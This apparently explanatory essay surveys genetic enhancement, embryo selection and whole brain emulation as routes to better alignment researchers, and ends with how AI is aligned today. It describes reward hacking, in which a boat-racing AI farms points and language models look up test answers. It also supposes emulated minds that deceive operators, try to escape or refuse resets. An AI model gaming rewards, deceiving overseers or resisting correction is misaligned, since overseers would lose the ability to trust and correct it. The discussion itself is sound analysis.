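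The table applies the formula to different numbers of embryos and different scores. It assumes that the score predicts as well among siblings as among strangers and that every embryo could become a healthy baby.

| Embryos | i | Gain if R² = 0.05 | Gain if R² = 0.12 | Gain if R² = 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.3 | 2.1 | 4.2 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 2.8 | 4.3 | 8.7 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.6 | 5.7 | 11.5 |
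| 100 | 2.51 | 5.9 | 9.2 | 18.8 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 7.7 | 11.9 | 24.3 |

Choosing from a hundred times as many embryos only about doubles the gain, because each additional embryo is less likely to beat the best one so far. A more accurate genetic score helps more, but with ten embryos the gain would be less than one standard deviation even if the score explained half of the differences in intelligence between people.

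The table also explains most of the disagreement among published estimates. In *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, Shulman and Bostrom (2014) gave a gain of 11.5 points for the best of ten embryos. *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016) repeats that figure in a summary of their calculations. They were estimating what a very good future score could do, and assumed that predicted IQ varies among siblings with a standard deviation of 7.5 points, equivalent to an R² of 0.50. Karavani and colleagues used an existing score, simulated embryos from the DNA of real adults, and found a gain of about 3 points from ten embryos, or 2.5 from five. They expected the gain from ten to reach about 6 points if researchers quadrupled R².

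A sceptical essay, *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, also gives a figure of about 6 points from ten embryos, and calls this an upper bound for scores built by the usual methods. If the company's sibling result of 0.36 is correct, the formula gives 5.9. The two estimates are therefore nearly the same, and the disagreement is over whether existing scores have already reached that level.

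Couples will usually gain less. A typical IVF cycle yields about five viable embryos, and older mothers have fewer because more of their embryos have the wrong number of chromosomes (about 35 per cent at age 35 and 60 per cent at 40, according to Karavani and colleagues). The best embryo may not survive freezing, and the next may fail to implant. The independent researcher Gwern Branwen modelled these losses in *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, using data from two groups of patients and the best score available in 2016. The gain fell from about 3 points for an ideal choice among ten embryos to 0.39 in one group and 0.68 in the other. Proportional losses would reduce a gain of 5.7 points to roughly 1.

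The result for any one child is also very uncertain. Karavani and colleagues tested this using height in 28 large families with adult children. The child with the highest genetic score for height was the tallest in only seven families, and in five families that child was shorter than the siblings' average. For IQ, they considered an optimistic case in which selection raised the expected value from 100 to 106. The child would still have about a one in four chance of being below the population average.

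A small average gain could still matter if many people had it, because the proportional increase would be largest among exceptional people. About one person in 31,000 has an IQ above 160. Raising a group's average by five points would make such people nearly four times as common in that group. If one birth in ten benefited, a country would have almost 30 per cent more of them. But that would take far more IVF than people use today, and most couples would gain less than five points. An IQ of 160 is also far below Benson-Tilsen's goal.

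Parents care about other traits too, and selecting for several at once reduces the gain in each. With four unrelated traits of equal importance, the gain in IQ would be half what it would be if parents selected for IQ alone. Selecting for intelligence also affects traits that are genetically linked to it. Karavani and colleagues note that variants associated with higher IQ are also associated with a lower risk of most psychiatric disorders, but a higher risk of autism and anorexia.

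### Stronger forms of selection

To get past the limit of a few embryos, researchers would need to make eggs in the laboratory, perhaps by turning skin cells into stem cells and then into eggs. Branwen thought that selecting among hundreds of embryos might then raise intelligence by one or two standard deviations. With a score that explains 12 per cent of the variance, the gain in the table is less than one standard deviation even with a thousand embryos, so reaching his estimate would require better scores as well as more eggs.

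Iterated embryo selection avoids this problem by repeating the selection. According to the reference article *Iterated embryo selection*, Carl Shulman described the idea in its current form in 2009. A laboratory would choose the best embryos from a large set, turn their cells into eggs and sperm, combine these to make new embryos, and choose again. Animal breeders do something similar, but they must wait for each generation to mature. Shulman and Bostrom expected new eggs and sperm to mature in six months or less. Choosing the best of ten embryos raises the polygenic score by about 1.1 standard deviations, so a gain of ten standard deviations would take at least nine rounds. Nine rounds would take up to about five years. Later rounds would probably gain less as the useful variation ran out.

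Nobody can yet do this with human cells, and it would have a drawback for families even if it worked. Inbreeding brings harmful variants together, so a laboratory would have to start with cells from many donors. The resulting children would be less closely related to the parents who raised them, and more closely related to one another, than ordinary children are. Branwen guessed that a programme would cost between $1 million and $100 million, which a laboratory could recover only by using the same stock for many families.

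Benson-Tilsen favours a variation that makes no embryos until the end. It relies on meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm. Meiosis shuffles a person's paired chromosomes and passes on one of each pair. If scientists learned to make cells go through meiosis in a dish and keep growing afterwards, they could select among the cells directly. He estimates that this method could raise a polygenic score by more than ten standard deviations in a few months for very roughly $100,000.

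Chromosome selection could produce a large gain in a single step. A child inherits one chromosome from each of a parent's 23 pairs, and an ordinary embryo gets a random mixture of better and worse ones, which largely cancel out. If a laboratory could choose the better chromosome from every pair in both parents, the expected gain would be 0.56 × √46, or about 3.8 standard deviations of the polygenic score, treating all chromosomes as the same size and ignoring the shuffling within pairs. With R² at 0.12, this is worth about 20 IQ points. A couple relying on chance would need some 70 trillion embryos to get the same combination. But laboratories would have to identify and move individual chromosomes without damaging them, and Branwen could find no direct way to do this when he wrote.

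### Editing embryos and adult brains

Germline editing changes the DNA of an embryo, or of cells that will become eggs or sperm, so that the person's descendants can inherit the change. CRISPR, the best-known method, uses an enzyme that cuts DNA at a chosen place. Children had been born from edited embryos by 2019, but changing one gene is very different from changing the hundreds or more that influence intelligence. Each cut can go wrong or damage DNA elsewhere.

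Editing also requires better information than selection does. People inherit DNA in long stretches, so a variant that has no effect on intelligence may still predict higher intelligence because it usually sits near one that raises it. An embryo selected for the first variant will probably have the second too, but inserting only the first by editing would not raise intelligence. Until geneticists know which variants affect intelligence, many edits would add risk for no benefit.

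According to *SRG 4*, Bostrom described another use of editing, which he called "spell-checking". Everyone carries many rare mutations, most of them harmless or slightly harmful, and editing could replace them with the common versions. This might improve both health and intelligence without anyone having to find variants for genius. It would require a very large number of accurate edits, and perhaps the chemical synthesis of whole chromosomes.

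Editing the brain cells of adults appeals to people worried about AI because the patient can consent and a researcher could benefit without waiting for a child to grow up. But a virus or other carrier would have to deliver the edits to billions of cells, and it would miss many of them. Some of the relevant genes also act while the brain is developing, so changing them in an adult may achieve nothing. Benson-Tilsen gives an "optimistic ceiling" of two or three standard deviations, or 30 to 45 IQ points. That would count as strong amplification, but he offers no experiment in which editing made an adult more intelligent.

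### How ten standard deviations become fifty points

Benson-Tilsen thinks that germline methods will work, and he supports this with a calculation. A polygenic score that explains 12 per cent of the variance in IQ has a correlation with IQ of √0.12, or about 0.35, which he rounds down to one third. Someone whose score is one standard deviation above average should therefore have an IQ about a third of a standard deviation, or 5 points, above average. He calls a rise in the polygenic score raw selection, and ten standard deviations of it would add about 50 IQ points.

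The arithmetic is right, but the correlation may be too high for this purpose, since it includes some of the effect of upbringing. If the correlation is only a tenth lower among siblings, as in the company's results, the gain is about 45 points. If the true R² is nearer the 4.9 per cent that *Science fictions are outpacing science facts* gives for existing IQ scores, the gain is about 33 points, which would still be very large.

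It is harder to know whether the relationship between genetic score and intelligence stays linear at extreme scores. A score ten standard deviations above average would occur by chance in about one in 10²³ people, so nobody has ever observed the effects of such a genome. Evidence from height is a little reassuring. Karavani and colleagues mention an extraordinarily tall basketball player whose height score was more than four standard deviations above average, so the effects of height variants evidently still add up at that level. But ten standard deviations is much further from the average, and variants that each help a normal brain might interfere with one another when a child has nearly all of them.

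Side effects would also grow with stronger selection. If, for illustration, the polygenic score for intelligence had a correlation of 0.2 with the score for some disorder, choosing the best of ten embryos would raise the disorder's score by about a fifth of a standard deviation, which few families would notice. Ten standard deviations of selection would raise it by two. A laboratory could also select against the disorder and accept a smaller gain in intelligence, but only if it knew about the disorder and had a good score for it. Dairy cattle and broiler chickens bred intensively for production and growth have developed serious health problems.

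Even if every assumption holds, a gain of 50 points would bring an average child to 150, well short of the 205 that Benson-Tilsen wants. If the polygenic score has a correlation of one third with intelligence, raising intelligence by seven standard deviations would require raising the score by 21. He gives his figures as minimums, and better polygenic scores or unusually intelligent parents would narrow the gap. But reaching 205 would still require extending the straight-line assumption further into the range where it has the least evidence. An intermediate test would be to raise the score by three or four standard deviations, to levels that some people already have, and see how the children turned out.

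The main technical obstacle is a cell's epigenetic state, the set of chemical marks and other features that control which of its genes are active. Eggs and sperm acquire a special state as they develop, and an embryo without it may die or grow abnormally. A laboratory could therefore produce a cell with exactly the DNA it wanted and still be unable to turn it into a healthy baby. Benson-Tilsen says scientists don't fully understand what the right state is or how to put a cell into it, and he considers the second problem the main bottleneck. One possible workaround is to assemble the genome from chromosomes taken from natural eggs and sperm, which already have the right marks.

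Branwen cites human cloning as a warning to anyone forecasting such work. Many people assumed it would soon follow animal cloning, but as far as he knew, nobody had cloned a human. Researchers can show that something is possible in a laboratory animal and never develop it into a treatment for people.

### Algernon's law

If a few genetic changes could make people far more intelligent, it is odd that evolution hasn't already made those changes. Benson-Tilsen calls this objection Algernon's law, after *Flowers for Algernon*, a story in which an operation briefly makes a mouse and then a man brilliant. In his version, if evolution could have made a change to the human brain but didn't, the change must be neutral or harmful to reproductive success. A change that increases intelligence must then either have a hidden drawback or be one that evolution had no way to reach.

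The law is about reproduction, but people want other things too. A genetic variant that made a woman so absorbed in mathematics that she had one child instead of four would be selected against, but she might be perfectly happy with it. Conditions have also changed. A brain that burned more energy could have been fatal in a famine, but most people in rich countries could easily eat a little more.

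Benson-Tilsen also argues that natural selection is limited in strength. New mutations appear in every generation, most of them slightly harmful, and selection removes them slowly. A laboratory could remove many at once. This is his best reply on genetics because it explains how intelligence could rise without a trade-off. Harmful variants that selection has not yet removed would lower both intelligence and health. Variants associated with higher IQ are also associated with lower risk of most psychiatric disorders, which fits this explanation.

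Autism and anorexia don't fit it so well, and they suggest that some variants do involve a trade-off. The law gives little reason to fear a gain of five points, since many healthy people are already that much more intelligent than average. It is a better reason for caution about IQs that no human has had, because any drawback that kept them from evolving might appear only at that level. Medicine could solve some drawbacks, such as a difficult birth for a baby with a larger head. Others might affect a person's sanity or concern for other people, which would matter a great deal in someone chosen to work on AI.

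### Companies, funders and the law

Companies already sell the weakest of these methods, embryo selection. *How to Make Superbabies*, an article by an advocate of the technology, describes a start-up called Heliospect that quietly offered to rank couples' embryos by disease risk, likelihood of dropping out of school and predicted intelligence. In the interview *How Much Can Embryo Selection Increase IQ?*, Jonathan Anomaly of Herasight, another embryo selection company, discussed why most parents don't just choose the embryo with the highest predicted IQ. If customers mainly want to avoid disease, their spending may fund better DNA tests but produce few people selected for intelligence.

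Companies are selling polygenic embryo screening ahead of the clinical evidence. *Foretelling the Future*, a 2025 review, describes the practice as experimental and notes that most of the data comes from models. Nobody has followed a large group of selected children to adulthood to see whether they score higher on intelligence tests.

A small group of people supports strong amplification. They held a Reproductive Frontiers Summit in Berkeley in June 2025 and scheduled another for June 2026. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, a philanthropic funder, planned to give $2 million to $4 million in 2026 to organisations working on human self-enhancement and empowerment, a category that includes genetics and brain interfaces. This is very little money for a field that needs new stem-cell biology. Most of the progress will probably come from scientists trying to treat infertility, who also want to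 make eggs and sperm from other cells.

Laws on embryo selection vary widely. When Karavani and colleagues surveyed them in 2019, much of Europe allowed genetic testing of embryos only for a high risk of a serious medical condition. The United Kingdom had an official list of permitted conditions, and China and Israel did not allow selection for traits. The United States didn't regulate what clinics could select for, so a couple from a country with a ban could travel to an American clinic if they had the money.

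Some experts want tighter rules. In *Precautions for polygenic embryo selection*, Ishii (2026) expects the practice to spread despite the uncertainty because parents want desirable traits for their children. He proposes that professional bodies warn parents and that governments consider prohibiting the practice, with a possible later exception for serious adult-onset diseases. A ban would prevent a gain of a few IQ points, but it would affect plans for strong amplification more by removing the customers whose fees pay for improvements in the technique.

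### Objections to heritable change

Children can't consent before birth to having their genomes selected or altered. The usual reply is that they don't consent to their parents' other choices either, including whom to have children with. This reply works fairly well for embryo selection, because the couple could have conceived any of the embryos by chance. It works less well for a genome far outside the human range, which would expose the child to unknown risks that the child might pass on to the next generation. Benson-Tilsen suggests that the same methods could give the child exceptional health and sanity, but this assumes that scientists already understand the genome well enough to avoid harm.

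Parents who had paid for a genius might also be disappointed. Ishii warns of false expectations, treating children as objects, and stigma towards people with traits that others select against. Benson-Tilsen's purpose would add to the pressure, because a girl who knew that her parents and their funders had created her to save the world from AI would find it hard to tell them she wanted a different career, such as music.

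Access would be unequal from the start, since IVF is expensive and physically demanding. Branwen predicted that if the children of existing IVF patients gained one or two standard deviations in intelligence, they would dominate elite positions in the next generation. The tests also work better for some families, because polygenic scores predict best in populations like the ones researchers studied, as *Polygenic risk scores and embryonic screening* explains. Aporia reports that the company's score kept 64 per cent of its strength in a sample of black Americans. At that rate, the 5.9-point gain from choosing among ten embryos would fall to 3.8 points for the same price. Subsidies could help poorer couples pay, but improving the score for people of other ancestries would take much larger studies of those populations.

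Many people oppose raising intelligence through genetics because of the history of eugenics. Francis Galton, who developed eugenics, envisioned breeding people for higher intelligence, and governments later forcibly sterilised people whose mental traits officials considered undesirable. Advocates answer that their proposal is voluntary. *The effective altruist case for using genetic enhancement* argues that choice makes enhancement morally incomparable to those atrocities, and that people who want to ban the technology are the ones proposing coercion in reproduction.

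Parental consent removes the worst feature of the old programmes, but people can feel forced even without a law. If most children at a school had an advantage of 30 points, a couple who would rather leave their child's genes to chance might feel unable to. Karavani and colleagues cite one scholar who has argued that parents have a moral obligation to select the best children, and doctors or insurers could come to expect this of parents.

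Fear of AI could also give governments a reason to interfere. If officials believed that their country's survival depended on having enough geniuses in twenty years, they might pay couples to take part, require scientists to share embryos, or direct the children's education from an early age. A voluntary programme would need safeguards against this in advance, including a rule that the children have no obligation to work in AI research.

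## Copying human brains into computers first

In whole brain emulation, engineers would scan a volunteer's brain, build a computer model detailed enough to think and behave as she would, and run it faster than a living brain or in many copies. They could choose adults whose abilities and character are already known, whereas genetically enhanced children would need about twenty years to grow up, and nobody could be sure beforehand what kind of adults they would become. If emulation arrived before superintelligence, the copies could guide the move to more capable machines, for example by working on alignment or enforcing a ban on dangerous systems. Supporters expect the copies to be trustworthy because they would start out with human values, which nobody knows how to program into an AI.

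Such a copy has to do more than imitate the volunteer. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) adopts a distinction from Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom's 2008 roadmap, the field's founding document. A simulation produces the same outputs as the brain, while an emulation produces them through the same internal causes, at some chosen level of biological detail. A language model trained on a woman's diary is a simulation. It could write convincingly in her style, but if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it would probably make one up. An emulation would recall the memory or report that it had none.

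### From brain tissue to a running mind

Sandberg and Bostrom divided the work into scanning a brain, translating the scan into a model, and running the model. Technicians would preserve the brain's structure with chemicals, then cut the brain into very thin slices. This destroys the brain, so the volunteer must already be dead or die in the process. Scanners that work on living people are far too coarse to show synapses, the junctions where one neuron signals to another.

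Electron microscopes can photograph synapses but reveal little about the molecules in them. A newer method, expansion microscopy, swells the tissue in a gel until light microscopes can see the same structures, and uses fluorescent labels to mark particular proteins. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 essay based on rough calculations made with the AI model Claude, estimates that scanning a human brain would take one electron microscope about 190,000 years. Using many microscopes at once would cost around $100 billion. Optimised expansion microscopy might reduce these figures to 16,000 microscope-years and $4 billion.

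Software then traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. In one sample of human cortex, experts spent more than 3.5 hours correcting each neuron. At that rate, a whole brain of 86 billion neurons would take about 300 billion hours. AI has made this much cheaper. Zanichelli and colleagues put the full cost of mapping a neuron at $16,500 for the first worm and about $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. Even at $100 each, mapping a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion.

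The finished map shows which neurons connect, but not how each one responds to signals. To learn that, researchers have to record neurons in a living animal and compare their activity with their structure. Nobody has recorded 90 per cent of an animal's neurons at once. The closest attempts covered about 80 per cent of a young zebrafish's brain and half of a worm's neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues want to learn how structure relates to behaviour in small animals and apply the results to larger brains, where complete recordings may never be possible.

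Finally, a computer would run the model, connected to a simulated body that supplies sensations and carries out movements. Researchers would test the model against recordings they had not used to build it, and check whether it responded to disturbances as the real brain did. According to Rao (2024), in *Foresight Neurotech, BCI and WBE for Safe AI Workshop*, emulation researcher Randall Koene has a more demanding aim, which is to model one particular animal and have the model reproduce a memory that animal had formed. A generic model of the species would fail this test, so passing it would be good evidence that researchers had copied an individual.

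### Worms, flies and a cubic millimetre of mouse

The worm *C. elegans* has about 300 neurons, and biologists published a map of their connections in 1986. Nearly forty years later, a model called BAAIWorm can reproduce the worm's zigzag crawl and some basic sensing, but it can't learn and doesn't represent any particular worm. A 2023 experiment helps explain the slow progress. Researchers stimulated neurons one by one and measured how signals spread between 23,433 pairs. The signals often differed from what the map predicted, because neurons also release chemicals that reach cells they have no direct connection to.

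In October 2024 the FlyWire Consortium completed a map of an adult fruit fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* reports that researchers have since mapped a male fly's brain too, but describes modelling the human brain as still out of reach. Shiu and colleagues built a model with a simplified version of every neuron in the FlyWire map. It predicted which neurons respond to certain sensations and identified pathways involved in feeding and grooming. This is the best evidence so far that wiring alone can explain much of what a brain does.

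In March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly walking, grooming and eating beside a display of its brain activity. According to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, the company described the system as an emulation of more than 125,000 neurons. Eon's chief executive, Michael Andregg, wrote, "We've uploaded a fruit fly." Eon had connected Shiu's brain model to an existing virtual body. When the fly touched sugar or collected dust, the software activated the matching sensory neurons. It then converted the activity of a few hand-picked output neurons into commands such as "turn left" or "groom".

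The body could already carry out these commands. A real fly uses about 15,000 neurons in its nerve cord to coordinate its legs, and Eon's model had none of them. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* points out that a short list of rules (if dust, groom; if sugar, feed; otherwise walk) would have produced much the same video. Eon admitted in its blog post that the visual activity shown was "somewhat decorative". Kenneth Hayworth, an adviser to the company, said he had urged it not to claim an upload without very good evidence, according to Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?*. Andregg replied that uploading comes in degrees. By that standard, though, Shiu's model was a partial upload before Eon used it. Carboncopies, the foundation where Koene works, responded by calling for agreed tests of success.

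Neuroscientists at the University of Washington made the same criticism with an experiment. In *The digital sphinx*, they connected a model of the worm's brain to a virtual fly's body and trained the software between the two until the fly walked. A worm has no legs, so its brain can't contain instructions for walking. Reviewers noted that the team hadn't compared the worm's wiring with scrambled wiring, and that the worm's circuits might have supplied a useful rhythm, since crawling is rhythmic too. But the experiment shows that lifelike movement is poor evidence of emulation when engineers have trained part of the system to produce it.

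| Model | What it reproduced | What it left out | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAAIWorm | Zigzag crawling, basic sensing | Learning, a particular worm's identity | Zanichelli and colleagues |
| Zebrafish eye-movement circuit | How strongly groups of neurons respond to eye position | Most of the brain, individual electrical pulses | Zanichelli and colleagues |
| simZFish | Holding position in moving water, also in a robot | Individual neurons, a complete wiring map | Zanichelli and colleagues |
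| Shiu's fly brain | Responses to some sensations, feeding and grooming pathways | Cell shape, much of the brain's chemistry | *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* |
| Eon's fly | A few behaviours chosen from a menu | The nerve cord, control of the legs | *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* |
| Human-scale simulation, 2024 | The number of neurons, at 1/120 of normal speed | Any real person's wiring | *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* |

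Work on mammals is still mostly mapping their brains. In 2025 researchers published a reconstruction of a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, about 0.2 per cent of its brain, containing about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. People have checked only a small fraction of those neurons. The largest comparable human sample is also about a cubic millimetre, or roughly a millionth of the brain. It contains about 16,000 neurons, of which researchers had fully checked 104.

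*State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) suggests that emulations of animals with fewer than a million neurons, such as fruit flies, could arrive within the decade for a few hundred million dollars. These emulations would show which biological details matter, but a human brain has several hundred thousand times as many neurons as a fruit fly's.

### The slow changes that make learning possible

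A brain changes as it works. A neuron responds to a signal within milliseconds, and synapses grow briefly stronger or weaker over the next few seconds. Longer-lasting changes in their strength take minutes or hours, and the brain forms and removes connections over days and weeks. Scientists understand the fast responses fairly well but know much less about the slower changes, which depend on chains of chemical reactions, on which genes are active and on the production of new proteins.

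Most brain models keep the strength of every long-term connection fixed. A human emulation built this way might hold a sensible conversation for a minute, but it could not remember the conversation the next day or develop a new idea over a month of research. It would be useless for most alignment work unless its connection strengths could also change slowly over time.

These changes are hard to observe because the methods that show synapses in detail destroy the tissue, so researchers can't examine the same synapse again later. One alternative is to grow neurons in dishes, stimulate them in different ways, and examine each after a set time. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that a million such measurements would cost about $100 million, and a hundred million would cost $5 billion to $10 billion. Nobody knows how many measurements researchers would need.

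Small errors in these rules could change a person. Sedatives called benzodiazepines impair memory formation, and some antidepressants alter how people process emotions. Yet people who lose a lot of brain tissue can often still think and speak. An emulation with slightly wrong rules might therefore seem normal at first and gradually become like someone on an untested drug. This would be especially dangerous in a copy chosen for its good judgement, because its operators might come to rely on it before they noticed the change.

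Some people expect brains to tolerate more error than this. One reader of *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* argued that artificial neural networks keep working after engineers round off their numbers or delete some of their connections, and that large brains, which evolved in noisier conditions, should be at least as robust. Another replied that a tiny dose of LSD transforms how a person thinks. Random errors in different neurons tend to cancel out, but a drug affects many neurons in the same way, and so would a mistake in the model's learning rule. The first reader answered that experiments on small groups of neurons would reveal such a large error. Those experiments might reveal an effect like LSD's, but they would be less likely to reveal a change that appears only after months of experience.

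### Why emulations might be safer

If the copying worked, nobody would have to write down what people value. Participants in the workshop that Rao describes spoke of emulations as potentially "aligned by default", and Maria Avramidou of the University of Oxford argued there that a successful emulation should have the same values as a biological human. For example, if a government copied a cautious scientist who had been honest for thirty years, it could predict the copy's behavior better than a newly trained AI's, provided the copy really was like her.

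The operators would also have controls that nobody has over a living person. They could pause the copy, save it, and run it through a hundred versions of a difficult situation, including one in which it could seize power. If it became unstable, they could restore an earlier version. They could record the activity of every simulated neuron, but they wouldn't necessarily understand the recordings. By then, AI developers may understand their own systems better than the operators understand the copy, since they can design those systems and have spent far more effort studying them.

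Speed was once a large part of the appeal, because a copy that ran a thousand times faster than a brain could do a thousand years of research in one year. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that a detailed emulation would need about 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips, mainly to store the state of its synapses, costing around $40,000 an hour. The chips would have to exchange results after every tenth of a millisecond of simulated time. At five times normal speed, that leaves 20 microseconds for each step, and calculating the neurons' behaviour alone takes about 11. Ten times normal speed would leave only 10 microseconds, which is too short for that calculation.

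At those prices, a team of 20 copies working a 40-hour week at normal speed would cost $32 million a week. If one forecast is right, all the AI chips in existence at the end of 2027 could run about 5,000 copies. Better hardware would reduce the cost, and so might training a smaller network to reproduce the emulation's behaviour. But a network that only matches behaviour is a simulation rather than an emulation, so this saving could remove the main reason for trusting the copy.

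### Dangerous discoveries along the way

Some critics would welcome a finished emulation but oppose most of the research that would lead to it. They argue that some parts of the brain are easier to reproduce than others, so researchers will understand a few powerful mechanisms long before they can copy a whole person. AI companies could immediately use those mechanisms to build more capable AI, so emulation research would add to the danger until it fully succeeded.

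If a laboratory worked out how the cortex learns so much from a single experience, a company could use that learning rule to build an AI that needs far fewer examples than today's systems. The company would not need to scan anyone's brain or model the hypothalamus, one of the places where Steve Byrnes locates the instincts that train the rest of the brain. It would then have copied part of what makes people capable, but not what makes them care about one another.

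Machine learning makes this problem worse. If scientists don't know how some part of the brain works, they can train an artificial network to do its job and insert it into the emulation. The training would favour whatever performed well, whether or not a human brain works that way, so the emulation could become more intelligent but less human.

Several replies try to avoid this danger:

- Researchers could copy the brain without understanding it. But they would have to test their methods on small pieces first, and anyone who can copy a whole brain can copy a useful part of one.
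- They could leave out the slow learning mechanisms. This would keep the most dangerous knowledge from AI companies, but would also leave a copy that couldn't do research.
- They could work in secret until they had a complete emulation. The scan alone might need 1,500 to 4,000 workers at its peak, and they would all have to keep the secret.

A more promising reply is that brain research has contributed little to recent AI. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that spending $100 million on emulation would make advanced AI arrive only about a day sooner. Critics can answer that neuroscience has contributed little because it hasn't got very far. Their objection concerns discoveries it has yet to make, so an estimate based on the past can't settle the disagreement.

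The objection applies much less to mapping the brain's wiring, because a map contains no learning rule. A map could also help scientists find the circuits behind social instincts. Andrew Payne of the research organisation E11 Bio told the workshop that this might help with alignment. A funder who accepted the critics' argument could still pay for maps but not for research on how the cortex learns.

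### Copies that change or suffer

Even a perfect copy would begin to differ from the original as soon as it had experiences of its own. A copy running at five times normal speed would live through five years while its family lived through one, and their speech would seem very slow to it. It would also know that it was a copy, and the fate of humanity might depend on its work. Few people have faced anything like this, so even a person's long record of good behaviour would be limited evidence of how their copy would behave.

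Operators could make the drift worse without editing anyone's mind. If they kept copying the workers who complained least, they would eventually have a workforce that rarely complained, even about an unsafe order. Avramidou applied evolutionary reasoning to this problem and argued that people could shape the environment to reward cooperation with humans. Deliberate editing would be quicker but riskier, because an engineer who suppressed a copy's fatigue might also suppress the unease that once made the copy stop and check her work.

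Saved versions offer some protection, because operators could restart the copy from an earlier point. But they would first have to notice that the copy's values had changed and decide that the change was bad. People usually approve of how their own values have changed since they were young. A copy that had spent ten years thinking about ethics might sincerely believe that its operators wanted to replace it with a more ignorant version.

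Anyone who could pause, copy and reset an uploaded mind could also abuse it. The owner of a private server could force a copy to work without rest or torture it, then erase the evidence and start again. A copy would find it harder to strike or escape than a living worker does, because it would depend on its owner to keep running. Even a well-meaning company might run a copy through years of experience to train a cheaper model. Mistreatment would also create a safety problem, since a coerced copy would have good reason to deceive its operators and try to get out.

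Operators couldn't learn whether a copy was conscious and able to suffer by asking it, because it would give the same answers either way, like the body that keeps talking in Schneider's warning. The cautious policy would be to treat the copy as a person, with the right to refuse work and to contact people outside the project. That would protect copies but also limit the control that was supposed to make them safe. For example, a copy that could refuse a reset could prevent its operators from undoing a dangerous change.

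Supporters reply that laws and inspections could prevent the worst abuse. Early copies would be fairly easy to inspect, because they would need 20,000 specialised chips and so would have to run in a large data centre. Inspection would be much harder if the cost fell far enough for a private company to run a copy in secret. Volunteers could also agree to conditions before the scan, but a copy might later regret an agreement that its original made.

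### A second transition

Even if the emulations are faithful and their operators treat them well, somebody could later build an artificial superintelligence, as Bostrom pointed out in *Superintelligence*. Humanity would then have to survive both the arrival of emulations and the arrival of superintelligent AI. If AI came first and turned out safe, it could manage the arrival of emulations, so humanity would face only one great danger.

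Emulation may still be worthwhile if it makes the later transition safe enough. Suppose, purely for illustration, that going straight to superintelligence has a 20 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe and that the arrival of emulations has a 5 per cent chance. If *r* is the risk that remains when AI arrives afterwards, emulation first is better only if:

**0.05 + 0.95 × r < 0.20**

On these numbers, the copies would have to reduce the risk from AI by about a fifth, to below about 16 per cent, just to offset the danger they brought. Emulation research could also produce dangerous brain-inspired AI before it produced any copies, which would add to the risk they had to offset.

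Copied minds that think faster than people might well reduce the risk from AI. They would have more time to study a new AI before it could do much harm, and would find it less overwhelming than people would. They might also stop anyone from building one until they knew how to do it safely, or gradually enhance themselves and never build one at all. But such enhancement would change their brains far more than any drug does, with no guarantee that their values would survive.

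Each of these replies also depends on the copies arriving in time. According to the 2026 estimates, emulation would probably come after AGI, and would help only if countries had agreed to stop developing AI further. An agreement strong enough to last until then would already have averted much of the immediate danger, although the copies could still help people use the time well.

### Training an AI to imitate a person

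Some alignment researchers think that aligning an AI with a person is a slow, indirect way of uploading her. They argue that an AI acting for her in unfamiliar situations would need a model of her, and that as the model improved, it would eventually amount to an emulation. They see training an AI to imitate her as an early step in this process.

One proposed method would train a new network to predict a person's actions from recordings of her brain. Its trainers would start with recordings from just before she acted, then use earlier and earlier ones, so that the network had to reproduce more of her thinking and couldn't simply detect a choice she had already made. Rao reports that Catalin Mitelut of New York University plans a related project, in which he would record rodents' brain activity and behaviour and train a model to predict both, without first working out every mechanism. This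 might be much cheaper than slicing a brain.

An imitation of a person can behave differently from an emulation, though, just as the diary model can behave differently from the diary's writer. The two may act alike in every situation covered by the training data and still act differently in a new one, because different causes produced the same behaviour. Maia, the program that imitates amateur chess players, can choose a typical amateur's move without containing a copy of any amateur.

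Prediction may also require abilities that the person lacks. She only has to make one choice, while the network has to estimate how likely she was to make each of many others. A system clever enough to do this well might understand her completely but have different goals. Brain recordings could reduce this danger by making prediction easier, so that copying her own thinking became the simplest way to succeed, though nobody has shown that training would find that solution.

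It is also unclear whose values a language model has copied when it is trained on text by millions of writers. The writers disagree, so choosing between their values requires some rule. Companies also train their models for other purposes, such as completing tasks, which can make the models even less like any of the people they learned from.

An AI can contain a good model of a person without that model controlling its behavior, just as a con artist can know what people value without caring about it. In an emulation, however, the model of the person's mind would make the decisions. The claim that alignment requires uploading also seems too strong, since parents can care for a child without being able to reproduce the child's thoughts.

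Researchers could test how closely an imitation matches a person by training it on part of her life and asking it about memories the researchers had left out, as Koene hopes to do with animals. They could then have both learn the same new subject for several months and check whether they still made the same choices. An imitation that failed these tests could still be a useful assistant, but its resemblance to her would be no reason to trust it with decisions she had never faced.

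## Enhanced people or AI systems as alignment researchers

Supporters of genetic enhancement and brain emulation mostly want them to produce better alignment researchers. AI companies already use their models to run experiments on how to make other models safer, and they plan to give the models more of this work as they improve. Enhanced people would have to be better or safer researchers than AI by a wide enough margin to justify waiting for them.

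### How developers align AI now

A base model only predicts text. To turn it into an assistant, developers first show it examples of good answers. People or other AI systems then rate the model's own answers, and further training makes it give the highly rated kinds more often. Meta used more than 1.4 million human comparisons for Llama 2-Chat, an early chatbot model. Developers also write down the principles they want a model to follow. OpenAI publishes its principles as the Model Spec, in which it tries to balance safety against users' freedom.

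Training of this kind can reward the wrong behaviour. An AI trained to play a boat-racing game kept hitting the same targets for points instead of finishing the race. Researchers call this reward hacking, and language models do it too, for example by looking up the answers to a test.

Developers therefore test each model before release. Some tests are fixed sets of questions. Others are staged situations, such as those produced by Petri, a program that uses multi-turn conversations to try to provoke bad behaviour from a model. Interpretability researchers can sometimes find a pattern in a model's internal numbers that goes with a particular behaviour, such as refusing a request, and strengthen or weaken that pattern.

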